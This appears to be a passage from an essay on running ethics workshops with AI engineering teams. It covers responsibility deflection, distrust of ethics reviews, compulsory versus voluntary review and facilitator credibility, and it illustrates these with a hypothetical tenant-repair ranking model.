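Some harms also can't be traced to a single module. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk can come from how several suppliers' technologies interact. Suppose the repair team adds a translation module for tenants who don't write in English. It turns "water is pouring through the ceiling" into "the ceiling is wet", which is a passable translation by most standards. The ranking model then correctly treats a wet ceiling as less urgent than a flood, so the family waits a week even though both modules pass their own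 tests.

Engineers sometimes welcome their distance from users. A technical lead at a company that builds virtual reality software for defence clients told Widder and Nafus that programme managers acted as a buffer between engineers and users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His company was changing its processes to keep him out of customer conversations altogether.

Interviews like these can't establish that modular work causes people to disclaim responsibility. It may only give a respectable reason to people who already don't want responsibility. The university engineers in Lee and colleagues' study made much the same argument about partial information, but referred to managers rather than clients, which suggests that an ordinary hierarchy can have a similar effect. *No One to Blame* (2026) likewise describes how responsibility is diluted within a single organisation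 when several roles, teams or levels share it.

### When the engineer really can't act

Engineers are sometimes right that an ethical problem is someone else's responsibility. In a 2013 paper that Lee and colleagues discuss, Basart and Serra criticise the ideal of the "heroic engineer", who is morally strong enough to solve any ethical problem alone. Engineers work in complex systems where other people set budgets, sign contracts and approve launches. Telling them that everything depends on their personal courage is inaccurate, and Lange and colleagues add that it can make individual effort feel futile.

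The heroic ideal may even encourage deflection. The engineers in Lee and colleagues' discussion thought of ethics as a matter of individual conscience, and the main decision they could see was whether to work for the company at all. Engineers who think this way may stay and then see no further ethical decisions to make in their work.

A better test would separate the parts of a problem that an engineer controls from those they don't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The proposal is about regulation, but the same criteria work for a single engineer. The one who trained the repair team's model contributed directly to any unfair scoring and could find out about it with a simple test. That engineer may have no control over the launch date, but can still prevent some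 of the harm. Most deflections turn out to be partly true in this way:

| What the engineer says | What may be true | What the engineer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a policy decision." | Someone else decides how large a gap in scores is acceptable | Measure the gap and show it to that person |
| "Legal would need to weigh in." | An engineer can't judge whether the gap breaks the law | Give the lawyers the results and explain how the model produces them |
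| "Users accepted the terms." | The landlord agreed to a contract | Point out that the tenants didn't, and propose a way for them to challenge a ranking |

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) similarly advises engineers to accept that others have already set some constraints and to concentrate on the choices they can influence. Its example is a team told to keep birds off a property. The team may have no say in whether the birds should go, but it might well choose between netting, noise and poison.

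Even an engineer with no power over a decision may have a duty to speak. Under the older engineering code that Cech quotes, if someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers the public, the engineer must tell the client or employer what could happen and notify the proper authority.

Lange and colleagues read the findings from Lee's laboratory as a sign of "learned passivity", a habit of treating the ethical side of one's work as beyond one's control. Lee and colleagues don't use the term, and their study can't confirm this reading because they didn't follow anyone long enough to see such a habit form, or give engineers more authority to see whether they would use it. Asking whether an engineer has ever raised a problem can help distinguish passivity from a lack of authority. An engineer who lacks authority can often say who has it and what happened when they raised the problem, while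 a passive one may never have asked. The difference matters because a workshop may be able to break a habit, but it can't give engineers authority that the company withholds.

### How facilitators return the question to the team

Facilitators can make participants passive by putting them in the position of an audience or a class, even when a team has volunteered. In Google's workshops, Lange and colleagues noticed passivity more often when facilitators structured the discussion too tightly or spent too long framing a topic before inviting anyone to speak. Participants also sat back and listened when facilitators dwelt on the history of philosophical ideas or relied on the vocabulary of ethical theory. Expecting constructive argument from the start had the same effect, and calling on quiet people sometimes did too, as they gave short and reluctant answers.

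Lange and colleagues advise facilitators to talk less, treat participants as the experts on their own product and let them raise their own ethical questions. When someone passes responsibility to another department, the facilitator brings the discussion back to what the team can influence. If the repair team's engineer says that legal would need to weigh in, the facilitator might ask what the lawyers would need to know and who in the room could find out. The engineer can answer that without legal expertise or heroism, and the answer can go straight into a Responsibility Objective.

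These remedies are untested. Lee's study gives some reason to doubt that talking less is enough, since the facilitator kept his opinions to himself and the participants still assigned responsibility to managers. But he was following a research protocol, and his job was to draw out their views, not to ask what they could do about a particular project.

Another approach is to give someone the explicit job of raising ethical questions. Grohman and colleagues tried this with 32 teams of final-year engineering students, randomly assigning 14 of them to work with ethics advisers, who were philosophy students trained to ask open-ended questions. In recorded discussions, teams with advisers tended to raise a wider range of issues. But the advisers helped only where they and the engineers understood each other's task, which happened in three of the five recorded teams.

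A survey of 41 of the students measured how many sides of an engineering ethics issue they recognised, and found no difference between those with advisers and those without. Average scores fell from 49 to 45 between the start and end of the project, on a scale from 25 to 75. The researchers suggest that students' attention narrowed to technical matters as they moved from designing a product to building it. The survey didn't measure whether advisers made students more willing to take responsibility for ethics or more inclined to leave it to the adviser.

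Concentrating on what a team controls can also leave larger questions unexamined. The repair team can test its model and correct the scores, but it may have no say in whether landlords should rank tenants' requests by machine at all. If the facilitator steers every discussion back to the scoring, the team never discusses that question, and the people who could answer it never hear that the team had doubts. The team can at least send the question in writing to a named person with the authority to decide.

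## Why practitioners experience ethics as an obstacle or a threat

A practitioner can see the ethical issue in a product, accept some responsibility for it, and still not want an ethics team involved. Engineers on the hypothetical repair team may already suspect that their model scores halting English unfairly, but expect an ethics session to delay them or judge their work. They may expect this because earlier training or reviews went badly, or because their launch targets leave no room for changes. They may also have thought about it and doubt the motives or authority of the people who raise ethics with them.

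### Training and reviews that went badly

Some participants in Google's workshops saw ethics as a constraint on innovation. The facilitators whom Lange and colleagues interviewed said these participants had often just been through compulsory ethics training or an ethics review that had disappointed them or produced recommendations they could not apply. In one workshop, a team working on core computing infrastructure doubted that academic ethics was relevant to its work. One engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose outside constraints on the design. The facilitators later gathered that the resistance came from earlier corporate training, which had felt abstract and remote from engineering.

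A team may be unable to use a recommendation even if it is correct. Suppose a reviewer looks at the repair team's product a week before launch and advises relabelling the old dispatch records. The team has already trained the model, has no budget for relabelling and has promised a landlord a date, so it can either miss the date or ignore the advice. If a facilitator offers the same engineers a workshop six months later, they have some reason to expect more advice they can't use.

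Ethics advice often seems to come late. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These ethics workers said that product teams often consulted them at the end of development, for example when a model was ready to deploy. Consultations went better when the product was still an idea. One interviewee with a background in philosophy thought that early involvement would remove most of the teams' anger about delays.

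Ali and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure alone doesn't show whether the advice was impractical or the companies were unwilling to follow it.

Workshop participants who asked "Are you going to block us for saying this?" may have had such reviews in mind. The question is reasonable from anyone who has only met ethics staff with the power to delay a launch. Lange and colleagues don't make this connection, and instead link the question to facilitators who came across as judgemental.

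### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Even good advice given early takes up someone's time. Most of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study found product teams agreeable in principle, and to these teams ethics was more an obstacle than a threat. One worker said that nobody had been antagonistic, but that teams felt pressure to get the product out.

Product managers control much of the time and money, so an ethics worker who wants a new dataset or a fairness evaluation may have to persuade one to pay for it from the project's budget. Senior leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

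Metrics add to the pressure because companies direct teams towards a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue, monthly users or engagement, and tie promotions to them. Some product teams assumed that any fairness work would make their models less accurate or cost them revenue. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave often heard this worry, but did not find that his suggestions made models worse in practice.

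Ethics staff also face a heavier burden of proof. A doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on engagement had to look for evidence that leaving the product alone would lose more money than slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence, so the company carried on with features that raised engagement, and nobody had to prove that those features were harmless.

Engineers who received fairness tools often asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The ethics workers frequently had no answer, because neither the law nor research had established a threshold. People who work to numerical targets need to know when a task is finished, and they can't tell that from "make the scores fair", so the question has a practical purpose even if it can sound like a way of avoiding the harder issue.

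Frequent reorganisations make all this harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Ethics workers without formal authority depend on personal relationships, so a reorganisation can separate them from the colleagues who had learned to trust them. Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support one team at a time.

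Raising ethical concerns can be risky. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one telling teams to stop a launch, with no protection if they objected. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. An engineer who sees this happen to a colleague may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from ethics workers, and product teams might describe the same meetings differently. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, so many managers may have no opinion of ethics staff because they have never met any.

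The same point about priorities comes up in more than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Ethics staff often have to fit their evaluations into a product team's timetable, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Some practitioners see this and choose better-resourced work instead. The problem is worst at start-ups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated ethics team.

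Studies from 2024 and 2025 still find a large staffing gap between responsible AI and core development. It is less clear how product teams at the companies building the most capable models regard ethics and safety staff. Deng and colleagues call for research on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and stakes of the work may create different pressures.

### Doubts about motives

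Some practitioners distrust ethics work because they suspect ethics washing, in which a company invents or exaggerates its concern for ethics to protect its reputation. If a company holds a workshop mainly to be able to say it did, it is sensible for practitioners to do the minimum.

Interviews with people inside the industry partly support this suspicion. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most had formal responsibility for ethics, and the researchers call them "ethics owners". Nearly all of them said that their jobs existed mainly because of outside pressure. One engineer said that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

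An ethics job created in response to bad publicity can still do some good, but employees may struggle to tell whether it does. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Engineers therefore hear about public scandals and delays to their own work, but seldom about harms that somebody prevented, so a sincere ethics programme can look much the same to them as a hollow one.

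Ali and colleagues think ethics washing is too simple an explanation. The ethics workers they interviewed did get products changed, usually by finding allies or appealing to a shared interest. But the results were inconsistent, and an engineer who sees one team fix a problem that another team ignores still has grounds for distrust.

The tactics that make ethics less threatening can increase the same suspicion. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports wider use of this approach, based on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They could persuade product teams by appealing to product quality or regulation, but this didn't work for concerns unrelated to either.

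If the repair team's model misreads halting English, someone can argue for fixing it as a quality defect, but nobody can use product quality to argue about whether landlords should rank tenants by machine at all. Relying on business arguments therefore risks co-optation, in which the company absorbs ethics work into its existing aims. An engineer who hears only those arguments might also wonder why the company calls the work ethics.

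### Doubts about authority

Other practitioners object to outsiders deciding what is right. Lange and colleagues recorded the question "Are you imposing your values on us?", and the infrastructure engineer who called ethics subjective had a similar worry.

The claim that ethics is subjective gives engineers little reason to dismiss it. Even if moral judgements are only preferences, the repair team has already built some into its product. When it chose to measure success by average waiting time, it gave less weight to the few tenants who wait longest. An ethics session would make that choice explicit, so the team could defend it or change it.

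The doubt about authority is stronger. A facilitator works for the company, and no tenant chose the facilitator to represent them. Ethics workers also admit that they lack agreed standards. Ali and colleagues' interviewees struggled with questions such as how large an accuracy gap between demographic groups is acceptable, and several wanted regulation to set a standard for them to work towards.

But the tenants didn't choose the engineers either. Metcalf and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley's belief in meritocracy encourages people to assume that technical success qualifies them for any other task, including ethics. Engineers know some things a facilitator doesn't, such as whether a model could technically cause a particular harm. Companies sometimes treat them as the best judges of this, which also leaves them free to dismiss a harm as unrealistic. An engineer can know how a model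 weighs the word "damp" without knowing what months of damp do to a child's lungs. If authority is the problem, the tenants have the best claim to it, and both the engineers and the facilitator need to hear from them.

### When dismissal is a fair verdict

A practitioner who dismisses an ethics intervention as useless may be right, but the product may still have ethical problems that the intervention missed.

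The complaints about late and impractical advice are credible because ethics workers make them too, even though it would be easier for them to blame the product teams. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that an ethics process has to add value, because if it is only a roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". On this evidence, much of the dismissal is either a fair response to a poor intervention or a predictable response to working at a company that rewards launches.

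Some practitioners are also defensive. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described product teams who bristled at any concern, and others who acknowledged a criticism but said they wouldn't act on it. The clearest example is a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. When the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team, he said he hadn't needed to, because launches went through review, the company was well managed, and such issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had publicly criticised his company, including his part of the business, several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He had never asked the fairness team for advice, so he can't have been reacting to bad advice from them.

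Asking engineers what would have made an intervention useful can help distinguish fair criticism from defensiveness. An engineer who answers "talk to us before we train the model" has made a fair criticism and suggested a remedy. If an engineer wouldn't accept any version of the process, the objection probably isn't about the process. Even then, the engineer may be more concerned about a promotion than about their pride, in which case the company's incentives need to change.

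Nobody has measured how much dismissal falls into each category. Reports of agreeable teams suggest that little of it is open hostility, though a team can agree in principle without doing anything.

### Compulsory or voluntary

The people who run ethics interventions disagree about whether to make them compulsory. In *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Ali argues for formal authority and for compulsory reviews at the start of development. Product teams can ignore an ethics worker who approaches them as an equal. If a rule requires the review, the ethics worker no longer has to persuade each team to have one.

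Compulsion also reaches people who would never volunteer, such as the teams that stayed away from Google's workshops. Informal persuasion tends to miss such people too, because the ethics workers Ali and colleagues studied tended to work closely with people who cared and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or frustrated.

Regulation can bring resources too. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners used legal risk to persuade leaders to pay for responsible AI work. Some companies created roles and internal policies because they expected regulation, before anyone had enforced it.

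The case against compulsion is that people can comply without thinking. Ali acknowledges that a team might tick the boxes for steps it was already willing to take and skip the questions that need real thought. Older review systems have had the same problem. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, write that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, a hurdle to clear before the real work starts.

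Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts the required procedures without changing what it does. They cite research on American anti-discrimination law, which found that courts accepted companies' formal procedures as evidence of good faith even when practices stayed the same. Rules can also be poorly suited to the platforms they cover, and some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees feared that a law might make every platform collect demographic data about its users.

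The effect of a requirement depends partly on its content and timing. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that several public research funders require applicants to describe the wider impact of their work. Because the criteria emphasise public benefit, applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms.

Conferences ask about ethics after the research is finished. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the 2021 ethics review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that earlier studies didn't examine whether such reviews shape research.

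Google made its workshops voluntary so that they wouldn't feel imposed, but this only partly worked. A team lead or product manager usually signs up on behalf of everyone, so some participants may have no say. Lange and colleagues found that people could then feel the workshop was being done to them. The facilitators noticed this particularly in groups of 20 or more, where commitments were also more superficial. They recommend groups of 8 to 16.

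The dispute looks less stark when we consider who must do what under a rule. A company could require every engineer to complete a form, or require managers to set aside two days and a budget before a project starts. Both are compulsory, but only the second removes the shortage of time and money that ethics workers complain about. Deng and colleagues similarly want regulation to require or encourage dedicated roles and continuing training, as well as documents.

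### A compulsory review at Stanford

In *ESR* (2021), Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which is a test of whether people can accept a compulsory process. They set it up because the boards that normally approve research consider risks to a study's participants but not to society. Researchers can't receive money from a large AI grant programme until they complete the review.

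Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how the research design will reduce them. The programme first chooses on merit the proposals it wants to fund. A panel of academics from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reads their statements. Panel members can raise further risks, suggest collaborators or think through solutions with the researchers. The panel then makes a recommendation to the programme, which keeps the final decision.

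For example, an AI system designed to help students stay in education could learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The research team might respond by bringing in a specialist in inclusive education and checking how well the system works for different groups.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All of the large ones and 29% of the smaller "seed" grants went through at least one round of feedback and revision. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, and every respondent was willing to submit future projects to it. Researchers asked for more structure to help them think through the issues, whereas Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, according to an interview in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses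 ethical and societal impacts*.

The survey was small. A later version of the paper, *Ethics and Society Review*, gives 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the share who felt an influence and 87% to 100% for the share willing to return. These intervals imply about 26 respondents, about 15 of whom reported an influence. Respondents judged the effect on their own projects, and there was no comparison group.

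Willingness to submit again is also weak evidence of enthusiasm when funding depends on the review, since people will put up with paperwork to get a grant. The researchers' request for more guidance is better evidence, because they gained nothing by making it. The interviewers came from outside the review and the grant programme, which should have made it easier for researchers to complain.

The Stanford process avoids several of the faults that ethics workers describe in companies. It happens before researchers have settled on their data and methods, the panel helps to find solutions, and most seed grants needed no further round. The study shows that requiring ethics review doesn't always cause resentment, but it can't show which of these features mattered or whether product teams with quarterly targets would react the same way.

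Stanford has continued the process, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring it for the institute's grants.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before they allocate staff. The repair team would then have to discuss its old dispatch records before it received any engineers, when it would still be easy to choose different training data.

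### Attaching ethics to ordinary procedures

Companies can also build ethics into procedures that teams already follow. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a tactic called "piggybacking", in which ethics staff add their questions to an established process such as a privacy review. The team already expects the review and has scheduled time for it. Deng and colleagues recommend doing the same with product reviews, model evaluations and required pre-launch checks, because teams under pressure easily drop a separate ethics process.

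Responsibility Objectives apply the same idea to planning documents. If the repair team's promise to test its model on 200 pairs of requests is only in a workshop summary, an engineer has to find spare time for it. Once the team adds the promise to its quarterly objectives, the testing counts towards the team's targets instead of competing with them. The product manager then has to assign someone to it, and people will ask about it when they review progress.

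Lange and colleagues consider the link between workshops and planning documents one of the main influences on whether a workshop has a lasting effect, because objectives in those documents kept coming up in later discussions at Google. They also found that facilitators had to press teams to decide what kind of document would be useful to them. Teams close to a major launch tended to postpone taking part unless one of their own members pointed out the possible consequences of an ethical failure.

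Some ethics workers want to go further and change the company's main metrics. Someone once advised Dave that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics or fairness would change everything. At nearly all the meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, people discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual staff reviews.

But a measure can draw attention away from whatever it doesn't cover. The repair team could meet its target on the 200 pairs and never ask whether tenants can challenge a ranking. Metcalf and colleagues worry that checklists and software tools may give the impression that a team has finished with ethics. Lange and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with their own objectives, which can reduce an ethical commitment to a manageable task that fits the existing plan.

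### When the plan changes

Ethical commitments in planning documents can also disappear when plans change. One Google team held a workshop about a feature for business customers and drafted its Responsibility Objectives. Soon afterwards, an unexpected corporate restructuring changed the project's scope. The objectives no longer matched the work, and the team eventually shelved them.

The facilitators had also encouraged the team to produce other things, including a company-wide presentation and an internal discussion website. Both lasted longer than the objectives. The presentation attracted interest from neighbouring teams, and people continued to discuss the ethics of the product area on the website.

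Lange and colleagues take this as a sign that the workshop's effect was resilient. The discussion survived, but they don't report that it changed a product. The objectives, which would have required someone to act, lapsed because they belonged to a particular plan. The website could survive the restructuring partly because it didn't commit anyone to do anything.

A team can protect some of the practical work by keeping it separate from the plan. If a restructuring cancels the repair team's pilot, the pilot's objective lapses too. But the 200 pairs of requests could still be used to test any later model that reads tenants' messages, if the team stores them where its successors will look and explains why it wrote them.

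## What makes a facilitator and a workshop credible

Participants judge an ethics workshop early. If they expect irrelevant principles or a threat to their launch date, the facilitator has to change their minds before much useful discussion can happen. Lange and colleagues treat this as a question of epistemic trust, meaning whether participants think the workshop is worth taking seriously. Earlier research, including the STIR studies, recorded what ethics work changed but explained less about why scientists found it credible.

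### From design choices to follow-through

Lange and colleagues propose that facilitators' design choices affect how much participants trust a workshop. These choices include how facilitators tailor the scenario, present their own role and agree on goals with the team. They expect participants who trust the workshop to be more willing to take part, voice concerns and reconsider their views. This engagement should then improve the team's ethical reasoning during the workshop and make the team more likely to keep its commitments afterwards.

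On the hypothetical repair team, the engineers recognise their own product in the facilitator's tailored story and take it seriously. One of them admits that nobody has tested the model on halting English, and the team commits to testing it and later does. If the story had been about hospital robots, the engineers might not have taken it seriously, and the test might not have followed. Lange and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between a workshop's design and the team's situation a failure mode.

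They divide epistemic trust into five dimensions and list observable signs of each.

| Dimension | What it covers | One observable sign | Mainly reliance or trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the content bears on the team's own decisions | Participants connect an ethical concept to one of their design choices | Reliance |
| Authority | Whether the facilitators are credible and the ethical content is understandable | Participants accept a facilitator's challenge to their assumptions | Reliance |
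| Inclusivity | Whether everyone can contribute, including those who disagree | Junior members make substantial contributions | Trust |
| Agency | Whether participants do the deliberating themselves | They raise their own ethical questions | Trust |
| Alignment | Whether ethics seems to support the team's work | They put workshop outputs into project documents | Trust |

An engineer who thinks ethics has nothing to do with code generation sees no relevance in a workshop. One who leaves every decision to the lawyers lacks a sense of agency, and one who expects only delays sees no alignment. Authority and inclusivity depend more on what happens during the workshop, and increasing one can reduce the other. If a facilitator has impressive expertise, participants may keep quiet and wait for the answer. Four of the 24 failure modes that Lange and colleagues list are such conflicts between two dimensions.

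### Relying on competence and trusting goodwill

The last column of the table is based on the distinction between relying on someone and trusting them in the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). After someone poisons food on a shop's shelves, customers may keep shopping there because they expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Similarly, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. In Baier's account, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you while expecting that they won't.

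Lange and colleagues think participants need both reliance and trust to engage properly. An engineer on the repair team relies on the facilitator's competence when she assumes he understands how the model works. She also needs to trust him before she admits that nobody tested the model on halting English, because he could repeat this to her director. Lange and colleagues treat relevance and authority mainly as conditions for reliance. Inclusivity, agency and alignment add goodwill, a shared purpose and conditions in which it is reasonable to be vulnerable.

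Other philosophers doubt that goodwill defines trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main objections. We seem able to trust strangers without assuming their goodwill towards us, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some philosophers instead explain trust in terms of a moral commitment or a sense of obligation. This may be closer to what the engineer needs. A facilitator who keeps confidences out of professional duty would protect her even if he disliked the team.

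The five dimensions also don't divide as neatly as the table suggests. In Baier's later lecture *Trust*, trusting someone includes believing in both their competence and their goodwill, so competence is part of trust and not just a condition for reliance. Lange and colleagues' list of failures mixes competence and goodwill as well. They put the question "Are you going to block us for saying this?" under relevance, although it concerns the facilitators' intentions, and they put participants who feel attacked by a facilitator's questions under authority. The distinction still helps a facilitator work out what has gone wrong, because a better grasp of the architecture won't reassure an engineer who is afraid of being reported.

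Epistemic trust overlaps with psychological safety, a concept Lange and colleagues take from Edmondson's 1999 research on work teams. Psychological safety is people's confidence that they can disagree, admit an error or ask a question without being punished. A team can feel safe and still find a workshop pointless, and its members will then probably say so. A junior engineer may think highly of the facilitator but say nothing because her manager is listening.

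Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, found that people judge an expert's expertise, integrity and benevolence when deciding whether to accept scientific information they can't check. An ethics facilitator needs these qualities too, but doesn't want engineers to defer, because they know the product better and have to reach their own conclusions. An engineer who argues with the facilitator for an hour may be taking the workshop very seriously. Engineers also need to trust the scenario, the exercises and the link to their team's work, any of which can fail even when they respect the facilitator.

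### Learning to talk with engineers

Lange and colleagues believe that facilitators need interactional expertise, a concept from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* defines it as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. People acquire it by spending time talking with practitioners.

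Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, until he could discuss their research in depth and understand their jokes, though he couldn't run their experiments or do the mathematics. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist questioned Collins and a real member of the field online, without knowing which was which. Collins was taken for the physicist slightly more often than the real one was. Collins and Evans call this test an imitation game. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), they began using it to study interactional expertise in 2004, first with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch.

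A facilitator would need years to pass such a test, and passing it isn't quite the right goal. The test measures whether someone can sound like a physicist, while a facilitator has to ask something the engineers haven't asked themselves. A lower level of fluency may be enough for that. Gorman, a psychologist, spent parts of two years helping to supervise a student in materials science. He could not do any of the experiments and puts his expertise well below Collins's, but he understood the work well enough to discuss which experiments the student should do and why.

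Workshop facilitators don't have two years with each team, but they can bring a general understanding of how engineers build machine learning systems from one team to the next, and use the intake conversation to learn about each product. Google chose facilitators who knew some ethics and had enough technical background to talk with engineers. Lange and colleagues also recommend pairing people with different strengths.

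Fluency may win people over partly because of the effort it takes. Shannon Conley, a political scientist and one of Gorman's co-authors, joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver for three months with no knowledge of genetics. Its members feared that she had come to look for damaging information or to tell them how to be more ethical. She couldn't follow their jargon, even after searching online. At their urging, she learned the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA, well enough that a postdoctoral researcher photographed her results as an example for others. She also taught the technique to a doctoral student from another laboratory.

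The same researcher later encouraged her to lead a laboratory meeting on responsible innovation. She held an open discussion instead of giving a lecture, and brought up concerns that members had shared with her in interviews. He also asked her to help find speakers for a workshop on genetics and society.

Conley helped to write this account, and nobody independently recorded the laboratory members' attitude. Her skill may have changed it, but she had also spent weeks on the laboratory's routine work and let its members teach her. They may have come to trust her because she understood more genetics, had shown respect for their work, or had become familiar to them.

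### Plain words and real constraints

In several of Google's workshops, facilitators lost credibility by making technical mistakes. One proposed a solution based on a superficial reading of machine learning ideas that researchers and engineers had abandoned years earlier. Interviews with participants suggest that teams who volunteer are particularly demanding because they have chosen to give up their time.

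Philosophical vocabulary alienated technical participants in the early workshops, where facilitators tried to be precise by using formal definitions and words such as "deontology" (theories that base ethics on duties). After comparing incidents and informally consulting a philosopher, the programme switched to plain language that kept the same meaning. With the repair team, a facilitator could ask which tenants would have a fair complaint about the ranking even if the average wait fell, instead of contrasting duties with consequences.

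Technical language can also displace ethical analysis. Lange and colleagues describe discussions in which participants compared solutions with technical analogies and precedents and paid less attention to the ethics. The repair team might spend an hour on how its model splits unfamiliar words and never return to the family with damp. A facilitator who enjoys the technical discussion may be slow to interrupt it, and technical fluency can make a facilitator less critical of the team's assumptions.

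Participants also dismiss facilitators who seem naive about business. Engineers must deal with their superiors' preferences, market pressures, changing policies and other teams' goals. Lange and colleagues saw this reaction most often in experienced teams that were short of time or resources. They recommend acknowledging constraints openly. A facilitator who suggests relabelling all the dispatch records without asking about the budget gives the repair team an easy reason to ignore the suggestion. A facilitator who first asks which dates and costs are fixed may discover that the team could relabel a small sample before the pilot.

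A facilitator doesn't have to accept every constraint the team mentions. A launch date may be fixed by a contract, or it may only seem fixed because nobody has asked to move it. The facilitator needs to know enough about how products get built to tell the difference, or at least to ask.

### A technical mistake and its repair

One of Google's workshops involved an experienced team that managed a complex networked system. Halfway through, the lead facilitator said something wrong about the system's architecture. Team members exchanged glances, and several visibly withdrew.

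A co-facilitator who knew more about the technology stepped in. She told the participants they were right, acknowledged the mistake, and explained how her colleague's ethical point still applied to the actual architecture. The participants joined in again, and the group identified ethical risks arising from the system's technical dependencies.

A co-facilitator could correct a similar mistake with the repair team. Suppose a facilitator warns that the model learns from each completed job, so any bias against halting English will grow daily. In fact, the engineers retrain it only twice a year. The co-facilitator could concede this and then ask what happens to a tenant whose requests the model underrates in January if nobody will update it before July. That question gives the engineers a more specific problem to solve than the original warning did.

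In the Google episode, the co-facilitator admitted the error, showed technical competence and rescued the ethical point all at once, so nobody can tell which of these won the participants back. Experiments on public trust in scientists offer some help. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, asked people to read an invented interview with a psychologist. Depending on the version, he either volunteered that one of his past studies had weaknesses or said that it had none, and either accepted or rejected reforms to his future research.

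In the first of their two experiments, with 337 participants, admitting weaknesses raised the combined rating of the psychologist's integrity and benevolence by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale. It made no clear difference to his rating for expertise. Accepting reforms raised both ratings by roughly a point. The second experiment suggested that self-criticism helped largely because readers marked down the psychologist who denied any weakness. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues similarly found that people placed more trust in a scientist described as intellectually humble.

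Results were more mixed in an earlier experiment that Altenmüller and colleagues discuss, in which readers rated a science blogger who admitted an error higher on integrity and benevolence but lower on expertise.

These findings suggest that admitting a flaw mostly protects people's opinion of a facilitator's character. It doesn't show that anyone on the facilitation team understands the system. The co-facilitator showed that by working through the corrected description. But the comparison is loose, because the readers were members of the public who had to take the psychologist's word for his study's weaknesses, while the engineers had spotted the mistake themselves.

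Engineers may forgive a facilitator for not knowing something more readily than for hiding it, if the results of an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues also hold in workshops. In the experiment, 137 people read short descriptions of scientific authors and rated them on a seven-point scale. They gave a neurologist accused of withholding findings an average of 4.75 for expertise, and one who supported open data 5.90, although both were university researchers. A lack of expertise lowered ratings of integrity less, with a medical student scoring 4.62 and a professor 4.99.

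Lange and colleagues report that other teams were harder to win back, and that some facilitators did not recover their authority before the workshop ended.

### Who gets heard

Even when participants respect the facilitators, two or three people may do all the talking. This affects what the team learns and how fair the discussion feels. If the repair team's lead engineer had settled the matter first, the designer might never have asked about tenants who write English as a second language.

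Lange and colleagues found that senior engineers and managers often dominated while junior members deferred, especially in teams with a strong technical lead. This happened even when people had signed up voluntarily. When a senior person proposes the workshop, everyone knows they approve of it, which can give their opinions even more weight. Groups also undervalued designers, product managers and user researchers when they treated technical expertise as the main qualification for discussing ethics, even though a user researcher may be the only person in the room who has met someone the product affects, such as a tenant.

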